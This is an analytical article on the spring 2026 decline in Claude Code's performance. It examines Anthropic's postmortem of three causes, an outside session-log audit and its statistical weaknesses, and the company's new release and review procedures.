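Anthropic also does not give the number of tasks or evaluations. If each version were tested on 500 tasks and the change had no real effect, chance alone would produce a drop of three points or more about 15% of the time. A team that ran ten independent evaluations would then have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one such drop. Anthropic saw the drop with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Reverting the change was sensible even on uncertain evidence, since a mistaken reversal would mainly have meant some extra text.

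### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. People often suspect that a model has got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users made the same accusation about GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI denied making significant changes to its released models. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a theory circulating in April that users had grown used to the agent and were noticing its flaws more. This could have been true of some users while others were encountering a real bug.

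A total count of complaints can also hide a serious fault. If 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a bug raises this to 6% in the one session in 20 that it affects, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%. The threefold increase is obvious if the developers separate the sessions that had been idle for an hour, but they need a reason to divide the data that way. Cursor's separate baselines for each tool and model wouldn't have isolated those sessions.

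The overlap also made individual reports confusing. Between March 26 and April 7, a user could have lower effort, the caching bug, both or neither. Someone who switched to high effort and still had a forgetful agent might reasonably conclude that effort had never mattered. On April 16, six days after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, Axios reported that the company had answered Axios's questions about the complaints by pointing to a March 6 post on how to change the effort setting, which couldn't have helped with the bug.

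Anthropic couldn't at first reproduce the problems through its internal use of Claude Code or its evaluations. An evaluation that starts every task in a new session and runs it without a pause can't trigger a fault that requires an hour's break. Many employees also used a different build from the public one. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's servers, active only for staff, made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public builds. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

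The postmortem's dates also leave a gap from April 10 to 16, when none of the three changes was supposed to be in effect. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described widespread complaints on April 14. Some concerned earlier sessions, while others may have come from subscribers who still had medium effort or may have had a cause that the postmortem doesn't cover.

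### Laurenzo's audit

The most detailed outside evidence was an audit posted on GitHub in early April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Claude wrote it from the logs of one programmer, benvanik, who also published the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The data therefore describe one person's demanding projects, not Claude Code users in general.

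| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

By these direct counts, the agent edited with less preparation and needed more correction. But the baseline is small, since the percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. The programmer's work also changed, from at most three simultaneous sessions in February to ten or more in March, across ten projects. New projects and more parallel agents could change all three measures even if Claude Code stayed the same.

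A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced the agent to continue fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is even weaker evidence, because the programmer wrote the script in response to this behaviour and it may not have been running before March 8.

The audit also estimates how much the model was reasoning from the length of the signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median length of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February, and was around 600 after Claude Code stopped displaying reasoning in March. The audit concludes that less reasoning made the work worse, that hiding the text concealed the reduction, and that Anthropic was probably rationing reasoning according to server load.

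The evidence for rationing is poor. After the reasoning was hidden, the estimates were 18% lower outside US working hours than during them, the reverse of what users had suspected. The audit still infers rationing because the highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. But the highest median comes from an hour with 13 samples, and without the two hours that have 50 samples or fewer, the ratio is again about 2.6.

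Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that the analysis was probably misled because the stored logs left the reasoning out. This is a fair objection to conclusions about March, but most of the estimated drop occurred in February, when the reasoning was still visible. To explain that drop, Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, which since February 9 had let Opus 4.6 vary how long it reasoned, and to the switch to medium effort as the default in early March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to have caused a drop in February.

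InfoQ judges that the audit's symptoms "align closely" with the postmortem's three causes, but the dates don't match well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, before any of the three changes. The auditor wrote on Hacker News that the poor results came with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking disabled. If those settings applied throughout March, the lower default effort can't explain the results. The caching bug fits better, since interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between March 24 and April 1, a period mostly after the bug appeared. The length limit was introduced two weeks after the audit's data end.

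The postmortem therefore supports the audit's general complaint and the idea that an agent works worse when it reasons less or loses its earlier reasoning, but not the claims about concealment or rationing. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, although it told Nolan (2026), for *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure. All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, but we can't tell from how each one did harm how much a shortage of computing power influenced the decisions.

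### What confirmed each cause

Anthropic's explanation of the caching bug is the clearest of the three. It found a specific fault in the code that explains the forgetfulness and probably also the fast-draining usage limits, which had seemed unrelated. For the length limit, an ablation confirmed the effect. For reasoning effort, the evidence was Anthropic's earlier tests, which showed a small loss at medium effort, and reports from users who wanted high effort back. Anthropic didn't publish measurements from before and after any of the three repairs, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the decline each change caused.

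Anthropic credits users who ran the `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples with making it possible to find and fix the problems. Such reports are more useful than star ratings, which only about 5% of OpenHands sessions received, because developers can use them to find a particular trace.

In April, Cherny asked users on Hacker News for the identifiers of their bug reports. In the five transcripts Cherny read, every request had used high effort, so the lower default couldn't have caused the failures in those sessions. The agent had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another, who had supplied identifiers, soon had similar failures again. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it remains unconfirmed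 as a cause.

Anthropic announced several changes to its own procedures:

- **Public builds:** more employees will use the same version of Claude Code as customers.
- **Instructions:** every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and Anthropic will continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- **Releases:** changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will have a trial period and reach users gradually.
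- **Code review:** the automated reviewer will be able to read additional code repositories.

The last change came from a test on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when given the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary changes. That number matters if engineers have to check each warning.

Gradual releases would probably help most with small losses in quality, because they work like an A/B test and a large product can quickly collect the thousands of sessions needed to detect a three-point drop. They could still miss a bug that affects only idle sessions. Anthropic could catch such a bug by adding a test that resumes a session after a simulated hour and checks what the model receives on each of the next few turns.
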